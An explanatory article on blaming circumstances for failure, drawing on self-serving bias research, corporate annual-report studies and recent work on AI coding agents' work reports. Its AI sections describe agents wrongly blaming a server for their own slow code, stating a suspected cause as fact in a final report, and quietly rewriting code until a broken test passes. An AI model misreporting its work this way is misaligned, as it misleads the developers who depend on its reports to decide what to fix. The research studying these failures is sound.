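# Blaming the environment for failure, in people's accounts and AI agents' reports

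## What counts as blaming the environment, and when is it a mistake?

In psychology, an attribution is a judgement or statement about what caused an outcome. It is internal if the cause it gives lies with whoever did the work, such as their ability, their effort, a wrong step or a misread instruction. It is external if the cause is something else, such as a broken tool, an unfair test, unclear instructions, bad luck or another party. Fritz Heider set out this distinction in the 1950s, and later researchers found that people tend to credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure, a pattern called the self-serving bias. The distinction also matters for AI systems now that some of them carry out long tasks and then explain to a person how the work went.

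Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a function that removes duplicate entries from a customer list. The agent writes the function and starts the project's tests, which are small programs that check the new code's results against the expected ones. The only output is a message that the run exceeded its 60-second limit. The server may have been slow, or the agent may have written a wasteful loop that compares every customer with every other, which takes almost 50 million comparisons for 10,000 customers. The error message fits both explanations. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with nearly the same case. An agent in the role of executor attributes a timeout to the server, while an agent in the role of reviewer attributes the same timeout to faulty logic in the code.

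An AI agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a command, and reading the results. Its environment is everything else it works with: tools, files, tests, instructions, data and other agents. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of its steps, tool calls and results. At the end, the agent usually writes a work report, its own account of what it did and what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes this account from the outcome. An agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

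External causes of failure vary widely. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, whose makers plant faults around an agent while keeping the model and the task fixed. Some faults make a tool fail or respond late. Others send a request to the wrong tool, corrupt the output or trap the agent in an endless loop. An agent trapped in a loop looks just like one that has lost track of its task, even though the cause is external.

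Tests and instructions can also be at fault. A flawed test rejects correct work, accepts wrong work or checks for something the instructions don't require. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task calls for a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, the agent can fail "through no fault of its own".

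The line between agent and environment is not always clear. A layer of software called the harness passes requests and results between the model and its tools. When Anthropic evaluates an agent, it counts the harness and the model together as "the agent". *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a customer-service agent, instead treats the harness as part of the environment, along with the tools. The second classification seems more useful for assigning blame, because a model is not at fault for lacking a tool's answer that it never received.

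### Four cases and two errors

If each failure had exactly one cause, and each report named exactly one, there would be four possibilities.

| | Stated cause: internal ("my loop was too slow") | Stated cause: external ("the server was too slow") |
|---|---|---|
| **Real cause: internal** (wasteful loop) | Correct admission | False external blame |
| **Real cause: external** (overloaded server) | Missed external fault | Correct report of a fault |

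False external blame means saying that the environment caused a failure that the person or agent caused. A missed external fault means failing to notice or report a real fault in the environment. This category is broader than its cell in the table because it includes cases where the agent doesn't blame itself. For example, the agent may quietly rewrite good code until a broken test passes, or mention the timeout without giving a cause. A flawed test may also accept wrong work, so the agent appears to succeed and no failure prompts anyone to look for the fault.

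Real failures often have several causes at once. Suppose a run has a limit of 60 seconds, and the wasteful loop needs 50 seconds on an idle server. If the server is running at half speed, the run needs 100 seconds and fails. The same loop would have passed on an idle server, and a good loop needing 2 seconds would have passed even at half speed. Blaming only the loop or only the server would therefore be accurate but incomplete, and a third party might add that the limit was too tight. For such cases, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows a reviewer to record a primary cause and contributing ones. It also allows the reviewer to leave an episode contested, rather than force a verdict on the agent, when nobody can settle what happened, such as when two source systems disagree about whether a shipment took place.

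Failures are harder to attribute when they appear long after their cause. An ordinary program tends to stop with an error at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may surface only many steps later. They often surface as an error message from a tool, which makes it easy to blame the tool.

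### Bias is not the same as inaccuracy

The word "bias" can be confusing here because it has several meanings in the psychological literature, which Hahn and Harris (2014) trace in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. It can mean an unfair preference, a mere slant of attention or interest, or a systematic departure from some standard of correct reasoning. Not all of these are faults, and statisticians have worked out conditions under which a biased method is the better one to use. The self-serving bias is primarily a slant toward explaining one's successes by internal causes more than one's failures. This slant does not by itself show that the explanations are wrong.

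Comparing how often people give internal explanations for their successes and for their failures can measure self-serving bias, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are correct. Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, each succeed at six jobs and fail at four. Ana attributes all six successes to skill and all four failures to server outages. Ana therefore gives internal explanations for 100% of the successes and 0% of the failures, which is the widest possible gap. But if Ana did write good code every time and the server logs record four outages, all ten explanations are correct. Ben attributes three of the six successes to skill and accepts blame for two of the four failures. Both shares are 50%, so Ben shows no self-serving bias on this measure, but could still have named the wrong cause in all ten cases.

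Ana's pattern is what we should expect from a competent worker in an unreliable workplace. Suppose a worker's own errors spoil 2% of jobs and faults in the environment independently spoil 8%. About 9.8% of jobs then fail (1 − 0.98 × 0.92), and roughly 81% of those failures involve an external fault. The share of failures that really have an external cause is called the base rate. A worker who blamed the environment for every failure, without looking, would be right about four times in five. If the two percentages were swapped, the same habit would be right only about one time in five. So a high rate of external blame is, by itself, weak evidence about whether the blame is deserved.

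In research on social judgement, *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) reserves "error" for a judgement of a laboratory stimulus that departs from a model of how people ought to judge it, and "mistake" for an incorrect judgement in the real world. An error implies a mistake only if the process behind it also produces wrong judgements in ordinary life, which a laboratory demonstration cannot establish. Vision researchers similarly generally assume that laboratory errors come from mechanisms that work well outside the laboratory. Measuring accuracy requires an external criterion, meaning an independent way of knowing what was true.

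Attribution researchers mostly worked without a standard for whether an attribution is correct. According to Funder, active research on accuracy nearly stopped after Lee Cronbach published a methodological critique in 1955, and psychologists turned to how people form judgements, which they could study without knowing the right answer. Thirty years later, Michael Ross and Garth Fletcher wrote that most attribution theorists "are not concerned with the validity of the attributions" that laypeople make. As a result, the literature covers asymmetries in people's attributions far better than it covers their accuracy.

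The same split appears in newer work on AI agents, and Li and colleagues studied both sides of it. To test for asymmetry, they used 200 records of failed interactions, written by a language model that was instructed to leave the true cause undetermined. They showed each record twice to the model under study, once casting it as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, and made it choose between an internal and an external cause. A systematic shift between the two answers shows that the role influenced the model's choice, but it can't show which answer was correct, because the records contain no correct answer.

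Measuring the accuracy of a diagnosis requires failures with a known cause, so the study used tasks with two stages. A search step fetches evidence, and then the agent answers a question from whatever it has received. The fault lies outside the answering agent if necessary evidence is missing, and inside it if the evidence is sufficient but the answer is wrong. GLM-4.6 was more consistent on database queries than on financial questions, but less accurate. It changed its diagnosis with its role in 32.3% of cases on database queries, compared with 52.7% on financial questions, and its accuracy was 34.2%, compared with 43.1%.

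If a failure has a single definite cause and a model gives opposite answers about it in two roles, one of the answers must be false. A model that switches its answer between roles for 20% of such failures is therefore wrong in at least 10% of its answers. This minimum doesn't show whether the mistakes are false external blame or missed external faults.

### What the agent believes and what it reports

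Someone who gives a false explanation for a failure may not believe it. One employee may know they misread the instructions but tell the manager that the system was down. Another may say the same thing because they mistakenly believe it. Researchers who collect only these reports cannot tell which employee is lying and which is mistaken.

A common problem with AI agents falls somewhere between these, when an agent reports a suspicion as fact. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on an application whose audio playback was silent. During the work, a delegated assessment suggested that one component in the playback chain might not be receiving sound. The agent's final report asserted that the component produces a stream without audio data, "resulting in complete silence", although none of the agent's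 observations had isolated that component as the cause. The component may have been at fault, but Yang and colleagues count such a claim as unfaithful because it goes beyond what the records establish.

What an agent "believes" is harder to establish than what it reports. Researchers can read the reasoning it writes as it works, check which results it had received before it wrote its report, or ask the question again in different words, but any of these methods may mislead. The distinction still matters, both when a report falsely blames the environment and when it omits a real external fault. An agent that never recognised a broken test needs better diagnosis, whereas one that noted the broken test at step 12 and left it out of the report has already diagnosed the fault but hasn't told the reader about it.

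Yang and colleagues treat the quality of an agent's report as separate from the quality of its work. An agent can accurately describe a task it didn't finish, and it can finish a task but give a wrong explanation of what had been in its way.

### What the stated cause decides

An agent's report matters because few people watch the work itself. Yang and colleagues note that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent. An agent that resumes the job later has no memory of it and depends on the records the earlier agent left. Both the developer and the later agent use the stated cause to decide what to repair.

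If the report wrongly blames the server for the timeout, the manager will have someone inspect it, and that person will find nothing wrong. The tests may then pass when the server is less busy, and the wasteful code will go out to customers. If the report wrongly blames the loop, the agent will rewrite code that was fine, and every other team that uses the server will keep losing test runs. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review that draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, Jarmak (2026) concludes that many apparent failures of the model originate elsewhere in the system. A habit of always blaming the agent would therefore misdirect repairs too.

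Jiang and colleagues have turned this into a formal procedure for a food-delivery service, where an agent answers customers and its confirmed failures feed its next round of training. Before a failure enters the training data, an attribution step determines what caused it. Errors in the model's own decisions become training examples. Wrong or ambiguous written policies are revised, mismatches in a tool or the harness go to engineers, and the automated judge is recalibrated if its verdict was unsupported. If the evidence does not isolate a cause, the case is labeled "multi-cause" or "unknown". The purpose is to avoid training the model to work around a broken tool, which would make the workaround part of the model's behavior and leave the tool broken.

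This scheme treats timeouts as evidence of an infrastructure problem and doesn't count them against the model. That is a sensible default for an agent that answers customers and writes no code. But if it were applied to a coding agent, it would also excuse every timeout caused by a wasteful loop in the agent's own code.

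## How strongly do people blame circumstances for failure, and why?

Much of what psychologists know about the self-serving bias comes from variations on one experiment. A participant, often a student, takes a test of an ability people like to think they have, such as social sensitivity. The experimenter tells them they did well or badly. The participant then rates how much the result was due to two internal causes, ability and effort, and two external ones, task difficulty and luck. The group shows a self-serving bias if participants who were told they succeeded give more weight to ability and effort than those who were told they failed.

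In many versions, the feedback has nothing to do with the participant's performance. Krahé's (1984) German review of the field, *Der "self-serving bias" in der Attributionsforschung*, describes a 1980 experiment in which Bierhoff-Alfermann and colleagues gave people an unfamiliar kind of test, then told them they had succeeded or failed regardless of how they had done.

Real test scores would make the results hard to interpret, because people who do well on a test tend to be better at it and may be right to credit their ability. If the experimenter assigns the feedback at random, the people told they succeeded and the people told they failed are alike on average in ability, effort and everything else they brought to the laboratory. Any systematic difference in their ratings must then come from how they respond to the feedback.

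When the experimenter assigns success or failure feedback, that decision is the real cause of the result, and it is external to the participant. Participants who blame a failure on bad luck or an unfair test are therefore close to the truth, while those who blame their own lack of ability or credit a success to their talent are mistaken. So the experiment can show that success and failure change people's explanations, but it can't show that people are wrong to blame circumstances.

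A self-serving bias may not show that people blame circumstances more when they fail. Suppose participants rate the role of ability at 7 out of 9 after success and 5 after failure, but rate luck and difficulty at 4 in both cases. The gap in the ability ratings counts as a self-serving bias, even though participants don't blame circumstances any more after failure. In an influential 1975 review, *Self-serving biases in the attribution of causality: Fact or fiction?*, Dale Miller and Michael Ross concluded that people take extra credit for success, but found only minimal evidence that they protect themselves from blame after failure.

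*Self-Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings* (Mullen and Riordan, 1988) combined 91 statistical tests from studies of athletes. It found a moderate self-serving effect for ability, but small effects for effort, task difficulty and luck. The evidence that people explain success and failure differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they blame circumstances for failure.

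### How large is the difference?

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standardized mean difference, usually written *d*:

*d* = (average internal rating after success − average internal rating after failure) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the averages are 6.5 after success and 5.0 after failure, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

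*d* also indicates how often a randomly chosen person from the success group will give a more internal explanation than a randomly chosen person from the failure group. If *d* is 0, this will happen half the time. If *d* is 1, it will happen about 76% of the time, assuming the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

The largest synthesis of this research is a meta-analysis, *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004), which pooled 503 independent estimates from 266 studies. The average *d* was 0.96, and the bias appeared in nearly all the samples, though its size varied greatly between groups, as the table shows. The right-hand column converts each *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen explanation of a good event is more favourable to the speaker than a randomly chosen explanation of a bad one.

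| Samples | Average *d* | Chance, from bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | 75% |
| United States | 1.05 | 77% |
| Other Western countries | 0.70 | 69% |
| Asia | 0.30 | 58% |
| People without psychopathology | 1.28 | 82% |
| People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.55 | 65% |
| People with anxiety | 0.46 | 63% |
| People with depression | 0.21 | 56% |

Children and older adults showed the largest biases of any age group. Depression was associated with the smallest biases, but this doesn't show that depressed people see the causes of their failures more clearly, because even-handed explanations like Ben's could all be wrong.

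The average of 0.96 also reflects more than whether people chose internal or external causes. Mezulis and colleagues counted an explanation as favourable if it attributed good events to causes that were internal (in the person), stable (lasting) and global (affecting many areas of life). "I'm clever" is all three, whereas "I revised the right chapter" is only internal. Someone who accepts the blame for a failure but calls it a one-off lapse can therefore still add to the measured bias.

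Sport lets researchers study how people explain results they care about outside the laboratory. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 69 studies of organised sport with 10,515 athletes. The difference between how athletes explained their personal successes and failures was 0.62. The difference was 0.63 for explanations of a team's results by causes inside or outside the team. Athletes also claimed more personal responsibility for their team's successes than for its failures, but this difference was only 0.28 and was based on four estimates.

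These figures probably overstate the asymmetry somewhat, because Allen and colleagues found signs of publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to exaggerate it. The results also varied a good deal between studies, and differed with the athletes' sex, level of performance and the region they came from.

Explanations of real results, such as match scores or the profits in a company's annual report, are also hard to interpret because they may be accurate. Winning athletes usually did play better, and a losing athlete who says that the opponent was too strong is naming a real external cause. A difference of 0.62 in sport could therefore reflect a fair amount of accurate explanation. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by assigning the feedback, but participants may hardly care about the tasks.

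In some studies that Krahé reviews, members of losing sports teams rated their own ability above that of their teammates, which reduced their share of the blame. Members of winning teams tended to rate themselves below their teammates and credit the team's qualities for the victory. Krahé suggests that this resolves a conflict between wanting to feel successful and wanting to be modest. In another study, football coaches blamed their players' failures on causes that the coaches were not responsible for.

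### Do people explain their own behaviour differently from other people's?

In the early 1970s, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by the situation, while observers explain the same behaviour by the person's character. For example, a late employee blames the traffic, but a colleague thinks the employee is disorganised. Psychologists call this the actor-observer asymmetry, and textbooks long treated it as well established.

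Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies tested Jones and Nisbett's claim that people explaining their own behavior (actors) cite the situation more than observers do. The average difference between actors and observers was close to zero, because opposite patterns for good and bad events cancelled out. Actors cited the situation more than observers did when the event was bad, as Jones and Nisbett had proposed, but gave themselves more credit than observers gave them when it was good.

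So people don't generally point to their circumstances, but they do when something has gone wrong, as we would also expect from the self-serving bias. In their experiments on AI agents, Li and colleagues compared the roles of actor and observer using only records of failures. In people, the asymmetry between these roles survived Malle's analysis for failures and reverses for good outcomes. Without successes, the experiments can't show whether it also reverses in AI agents.

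### Protecting self-esteem

The oldest explanation is that people want to think well of themselves. Taking credit for success raises their sense of worth, and accepting blame for failure lowers it. If so, the bias should be stronger when more of a person's self-worth is at stake.

*Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) describes a 1976 experiment by Miller that varied what people believed about a test. Some participants heard that researchers had firmly established the test's validity, while others heard that it was new and that nobody yet knew whether it measured anything. Those who believed the test was valid gave more self-serving explanations of their results. A bad mark on a dubious test is weak evidence of low ability, so people have less reason to explain it away.

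A 1980 study by Meyer, which Krahé describes, measured how important an exam was to each person instead of trying to manipulate its importance. People who failed an exam that mattered to them cited causes beyond their control, but those who failed an unimportant one cited causes they could control. The pattern was reversed for success.

Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, conducted a meta-analysis of experiments that had varied 14 such factors, including the importance of the task, the participant's self-esteem, mood and status, and whether the participant expected to succeed. They classified the conditions of each factor by how much each one threatened the participant's view of themselves. The bias was larger in the more threatening conditions, as they had predicted.

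This is good evidence that the bias depends on what is at stake, but the classification involves interpretation. For example, expecting to succeed makes failure both more threatening and more surprising, and surprise gives people a reason unrelated to self-esteem to suspect the test. Either threat or surprise can therefore explain the same result.

The self-serving bias is smaller in Asian samples. According to Shepperd and colleagues, people in East Asian countries tie their self-worth to individual achievement much less than people in Western countries do, which could explain the difference. Some evidence from Japan also suggests that people explain their group's successes and failures in a self-serving way even though they are modest about their own. But people who value modesty may be less willing to praise themselves to a researcher, so the difference could lie in what they report rather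 than in what they believe.

In *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, Sicoly and Ross (1977) tried to produce a result that only motivation could readily explain. They told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed at a task measuring social sensitivity, and asked how responsible each felt for the result. Each woman then received an observer's judgement. Krahé reports that participants considered an observer more credible and accurate when the judgement flattered them. Sicoly and Ross argued that such biases were hard to explain without motives.

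Some attempts to confirm the self-esteem explanation have failed. In 1977, Iso-Ahola and Roberts had an observer present during the test, assuming this would make the result matter more to participants, but the bias was no stronger. Krahé objects that such studies usually assume a situation is important to participants without asking them. An observer may make one person anxious about their reputation and leave another indifferent, so the average result is weak evidence either way.

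### Ordinary inference from high expectations

Miller and Ross suggested in their 1975 review that people might give more internal explanations for success than for failure even if they had no wish to flatter themselves, because the two outcomes give them different information.

They made three arguments. People accept more responsibility for results they expected, and they usually expect to succeed. People also notice when their results change with their actions, as when they work harder and improve. If they try several approaches and keep failing, they see that nothing they do makes a difference. Finally, people mistakenly associate their own influence mainly with the results they want. Krahé points out that motives, and not only inference, may have shaped this last belief.

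Shepperd and colleagues illustrate the link between actions and results with the example of a boy who asks a girl for a date. When she refuses, he tries again with a new haircut, different clothes and flowers. If she still says no, he may reasonably conclude that the problem lies elsewhere, since he has changed everything he could think of. A programmer who has rewritten a function five times and failed the same test each time may suspect the test for the same reason. But this inference fails if all five versions contain the same misunderstanding.

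Expectations can have a large effect on how reasonable it is to blame circumstances. Suppose Nadia is 98% sure that she can do a certain kind of test, and thinks that one test in ten has a fault that would make anyone fail. Assume for simplicity that people pass a sound test if and only if they have the ability. Her chance of failing is then 11.8% (1 − 0.98 × 0.90). If she does fail, the probability that the test was faulty rises from 10% to about 85% (0.10 ÷ 0.118), while the probability that she lacks the ability rises from 2% to only 17%.

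Omar takes the same test but thinks he has only a 50% chance of having the ability. If he fails, he should put the chance of a faulty test at 18% and the chance that he lacks the ability at 91%. (Each person's figures add up to more than 100% because both causes may be present.) If either of them passes, they can be sure they have the ability. Nadia therefore credits herself for success and blames the test for failure, even though she reasons correctly and isn't protecting her self-esteem.

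Whether Nadia is right depends on whether she had good reason to be 98% sure. Shepperd and colleagues cite evidence that most people's views of themselves are too positive, and that people remember good experiences better than bad ones. Someone who starts out overconfident will blame circumstances too much, even if they reason soundly. Correcting this would require a better record of past performance, because urging Nadia to be more honest wouldn't change what she believes.

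Feather and Simon tested the role of expectations in a series of experiments in the early 1970s by asking people beforehand how well they thought they would do. People gave more internal explanations for results they had expected and more external ones for results that surprised them, as Miller and Ross would later argue. But in one of these experiments, success or failure also clearly affected the explanations, whatever the participant had expected.

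Around 1980, Walter Stephan and colleagues recorded how well people expected to do and why. Participants attributed success to internal causes and failure to external causes, regardless of what they had expected. This is evidence against the idea that people simply reuse the reasons for their expectations when a result turns out as predicted. If they did, someone who expected to fail for lack of ability would blame lack of ability after failing.

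In a 1980 experiment, Bierhoff-Alfermann and colleagues asked participants how well they expected to do, then reported a score that was either better or worse than expected. Participants gave more weight to internal causes when they succeeded than when they failed. Both results were unexpected, so the difference can't be explained only by people looking for external causes when a result surprises them.

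Krahé concluded from such studies that expectations have no decisive influence on the asymmetry. Shepperd and colleagues, writing 24 years later, consider expectations crucial. They cite research showing that people who expect to do badly show a weaker bias or even a reversed one. For example, early studies found a stronger bias in men than in women, but many used tasks, such as darts, at which men expected to do better. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel, women showed the stronger bias.

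Expectations affect how people explain their results, but experiments that measured expectations still found a difference in how people explained success and failure. That difference doesn't have to come from self-esteem. Even a person who is surprised to succeed was trying to succeed, and may reasonably connect the result with that effort. The experiments rule out a simple version of the inference account, in which surprise explains the whole difference, but not the account's claim that people link results to their own actions.

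Some of the difference between how people explain success and failure may have nothing to do with the self. Krahé cites two studies that sorted the explanations people gave in their own words. Whether or not their self-esteem was involved, people gave different kinds of causes for success and failure, and they cited external causes more often for failure. This makes sense for many tasks. For example, a train journey succeeds only if everything works, so people don't explain it by listing working signals, but one broken signal can explain a delay. In most experiments, researchers nevertheless treat an equal mix of internal and external causes for success and failure as unbiased. According to Krahé, they had neither a theoretical argument nor evidence for this standard.

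One alternative is to compare people's explanations with a model of how they ought to reason, such as the one Harold Kelley proposed in the 1960s. In Kelley's model, people should consider whether others get the same result on the task, and whether they themselves get the same result on other tasks. If everyone passes a test, someone who passes should credit the easy test. If only one person fails, and that person also fails at many other things, they should blame their own lack of ability. A self-serving person would instead credit their ability for the pass and blame the test for the failure.

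Krahé found only two studies that used this model as a standard. In both, people's explanations departed from it, but the departures looked self-serving in only one. Two studies are too few to show how often people's explanations are unreasonable rather than merely asymmetrical.

### Managing an audience

Both accounts assume that people report what they believe. In 1978, Gifford Weary Bradley pointed out that participants know at least the experimenter will see their answers, so they may be trying to make a good impression, whatever they privately think. This is the difference, described earlier, between an employee who believes the system was down and one who only tells the manager so.

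A desire to impress other people can't be the whole explanation for the self-serving pattern. In *The self-serving attributional bias*, Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon (1982) gave participants a test designed to matter to them, on which they did either well or badly. Participants' performance and explanations were public in some conditions and private in others. The pattern appeared in the private conditions too, and it extended to participants' opinions of the test itself.

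An audience can reduce the self-serving bias. In a 1985 experiment by Miller and Schlenker, members of a successful group claimed more of the credit when they thought their answers would stay private than when they expected the group to see them. People who claim too much credit risk looking boastful. In Japan, where modesty is highly valued, Kudo and Numazaki (2003) also found a weaker bias in public than in private. So some people may privately be less modest than their public answers suggest.

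Some people accept more blame for failure than credit for success, and Bradley had already argued that this too could be a way of making a good impression. Dale Miller objected at the time that an account that can explain both this pattern and its opposite doesn't predict which will occur. Philip Tetlock later acknowledged that it was hard to say in advance which explanation a person would choose to look good. To test the account, researchers have to specify which answer would impress the particular audience.

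Carlston and Shovar (1983) showed observers the results of supposed earlier participants, along with the explanations those participants had given. Observers judged people who took credit for success and blamed circumstances for failure to be the most able, and people who did the reverse to be the most modest. The effect on perceived modesty was stronger than the effect on perceived ability. An employee who blames the server for a failure may therefore look more competent but less modest.

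People also seem to become more cautious when someone could prove them wrong. Shepperd and colleagues describe studies of people with high social anxiety, who try harder to avoid disapproval than to win praise. They accepted more responsibility for failure and claimed less credit for success than less anxious people did. The difference was especially clear when they expected experts to evaluate them immediately or thought they would have to retake the test. Someone who blamed bad luck for the first result would be expected to do better the second time, so a retest could expose the excuse.

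### What happens when people expect to justify themselves?

Another approach is to make participants answer for their judgements. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), asked 77 students to write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, and then to grade it themselves on five qualities, such as clarity and logic. Before grading, about half learned that they would have ten minutes to explain and defend each grade to a doctoral student with expert knowledge of writing. The others learned that their grades would be anonymous and would go to researchers at another university.

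On a nine-point scale, the students who expected to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 6.31, compared with 6.82 for those who didn't. The difference is about 0.45 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic. This experiment's result is of only borderline statistical significance, but Sedikides and colleagues also found the reduction in further experiments.

In those experiments, the effect occurred because the students could be identified and expected someone to evaluate them, which made them think about their weaknesses. Neither the expert's status nor the fact that the audience was a specific person explained it. A separate experiment, *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, supported the same mechanism.

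This suggests that expecting questions can change how people examine their work as well as how they describe it. But Sedikides and colleagues note that their measure can't separate the two. A student might have given their own work a lower grade because they noticed a weak argument, or only to avoid seeming conceited. The experiments measured how highly people rated their work, not what they thought had caused a failure, so they are only indirect evidence about blaming circumstances.

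Accountability doesn't reliably reduce bias in general, either. Sedikides and colleagues cite reviews in which it sometimes reduced bias, sometimes increased it and sometimes had no effect. People tend to adopt the audience's opinion if they know it. The students in the Mars experiment didn't know what the expert thought of their essays, so they had no obvious opinion to adopt and more reason to look for problems. An employee who knows that the manager already suspects the server may adopt that opinion instead.

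### Lie detectors and self-deception

Psychologists have also tried to discourage participants from lying. In the bogus pipeline procedure, which Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971, the experimenter connects participants to a machine and convinces them that it can detect their true opinions. The machine cannot do this, but participants who believe it can have little reason to give false answers. Marc Riess and colleagues used the procedure in 1981 to study how people explain success and failure. They concluded that self-serving attributions involve both "biased private perceptions and distorted public descriptions".

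People may also mislead themselves, which even a working lie detector would not reveal. Von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin looked for such self-deception in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*. Participants succeeded at one task, failed at another, and then rated the importance of each. Those who rated the task they had succeeded at as more important were also more likely to cheat on mathematics problems, but only if they could excuse the cheating as unintentional.

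If these participants had simply been dishonest, they should also have cheated when they had no excuse. Von Hippel and colleagues therefore inferred that they were deceiving themselves, and found the same pattern in two further experiments. The evidence is indirect, because participants rated the importance of tasks, not the causes of success or failure. It still suggests why asking people whether they are sincere may not help, and a questionnaire on self-deception did not predict who would cheat in this way.

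### Can the explanations be separated?

In 1982, Tetlock and Levi argued that attribution experiments could not settle whether motives or ordinary inference caused the bias toward blaming circumstances for failure. As Kunda (1990) describes their argument, researchers could explain any study's results either way. An apparent effect of motive could always reflect a difference in what people knew, and an apparent effect of expectations could always reflect a motive that changed what people expected.

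In a 1974 study of teachers, Lee Ross and colleagues reasoned that a lesson's success or failure should matter more to professionals than to trainees. If people were protecting their self-esteem, the professionals should therefore show the stronger bias. The professionals did not, and the researchers took this as evidence against the self-esteem explanation.

Seven years later, Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer argued that the prediction had been wrong. Experienced teachers have qualifications and years of work to prove their competence, so one bad lesson hardly threatens them. Trainees have no such record, so they have more need to blame something else. Wicklund and Gollwitzer supported this with their own experiment. Their argument is plausible, but it means that self-esteem could have explained a stronger bias in either group.

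In response, psychologists increasingly asked how motives and inference work together. Anderson and Slusher (1986) proposed a two-stage model in which a person first draws on some of what they know about the situation, then uses it to choose a cause. A motive can influence what comes to mind in the first stage, even if the reasoning in the second is sound. Anderson and Slusher tested the model in three experiments, using a common method to make a task matter to participants' self-image.

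Shepperd and colleagues describe several ways people could come to blame circumstances for failure. For example, a student who fails an exam may ask "Am I smart?" and look for evidence that the answer is yes. The student remembers good marks, and the exam begins to look unfair. If the question had been "Am I stupid?", the student would have remembered other exams and might have reached the opposite conclusion. Researchers have produced this kind of difference in experiments by leading people to start from different hypotheses.

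People also demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. Thomas Gilovich described them as asking "Can I believe this?" of a welcome conclusion and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. A programmer who would like the server to be at fault may stop looking after finding one slow response in the log, but accept that the code is at fault only after ruling out the server, the network and the test. Each step looks like ordinary investigation, and the programmer may sincerely think it was objective. Shepperd and colleagues could think of no explanation for the different standards other than motivation.

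These explanations can't be fully separated, but some fit the evidence better than others. People show the bias even in private answers, so they can't only be trying to look good to an audience. Some of the bias remains after researchers account for expectations, which is evidence against the view that people merely respond to surprise. The bias also grows with the importance of the result, which is hard to explain unless motives play some role. The relative contributions of these factors probably vary by situation, and no experiment has measured them.

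Kunda and later researchers argue that motives have a limited influence on belief, because people have to find evidence that makes the conclusion they want seem reasonable. Blaming the server is much easier to justify from a bare timeout message than from a log showing that the server was idle.

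## When people blame circumstances, how often are they right?

Most laboratory studies of the self-serving bias can't show how often people are right to blame circumstances, because the experimenter decides who fails. Researchers need real failures and a way to check the causes people gave for them. Company reports allow a partial check, because readers can compare a firm that blames the economy with other firms in the same economy. Software allows a better check, because programmers can often rerun the same code.

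### How researchers code company reports

A company's annual report usually contains a letter from management to the shareholders. Hooghiemstra notes in *The Construction of Reality* (2003) that regulators leave the content of this letter largely to management. Auditors check only that it doesn't contradict the financial statements.

To measure attributions, researchers look for statements that give a cause for a result. In 1998, for example, Western Digital's chief executive blamed poor results on "excess capacity, over production and aggressive pricing in the hard drive industry". A coder would record this as a bad outcome with an external cause.

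In *Do top management performance attribution patterns matter to subsequent organizational outcomes?*, Lehmberg and Tangpong (2018) studied 100 American and Japanese firms. They collected the letters that the firms published after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. They removed the names of companies, people and products so that a firm's reputation wouldn't influence the two trained coders who classified each sentence. The coders agreed 90.3% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. A firm's score for external blame was based on the share of all its sentences that blamed outside causes for bad results.

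High agreement means the coders understood the sentences in the same way, not that the sentences were true, so Lehmberg and Tangpong refer to attribution "patterns" rather than biases. The wording of a sentence can also decide its category. A firm may write that profits fell because competition increased, or that they fell because it lacked the capability to compete. Both sentences may accurately describe the same bad year, but coders would classify the first cause as external and the second as internal.

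### What managers blame

Company letters show much the same asymmetry as laboratory experiments. Bettman and Weitz (1983), whose study Hooghiemstra reviews, analysed 181 letters from 1972 and 1974. Managers tended to attribute good results to internal, lasting causes they could control, and bad results to external, temporary causes they could not. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same general pattern in 208 reports from Singapore.

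Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983) studied the shareholder letters of 87 companies for the 1977 financial year. Successful and unsuccessful companies both credited themselves for good results and blamed their industry or the wider environment for bad ones, though the pattern was somewhat stronger among the unsuccessful. Companies whose share price had fallen further before the report also blamed outside causes more. This may be because managers make more excuses when investors are unhappy, but companies hit by a severe external shock also tend to lose more value and have more external causes to report.

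Whether a company is right to blame circumstances can depend on what its results are compared with. In Edward Bowman's research on 82 food-processing companies in the 1970s, the less successful companies complained about the weather and government price controls, while the more successful ones wrote about their own actions and strategies. If price controls affected all the companies about equally, a manager who blamed them could be right about why the company earned less than it had the year before, but wrong about why it did worse than its competitors.

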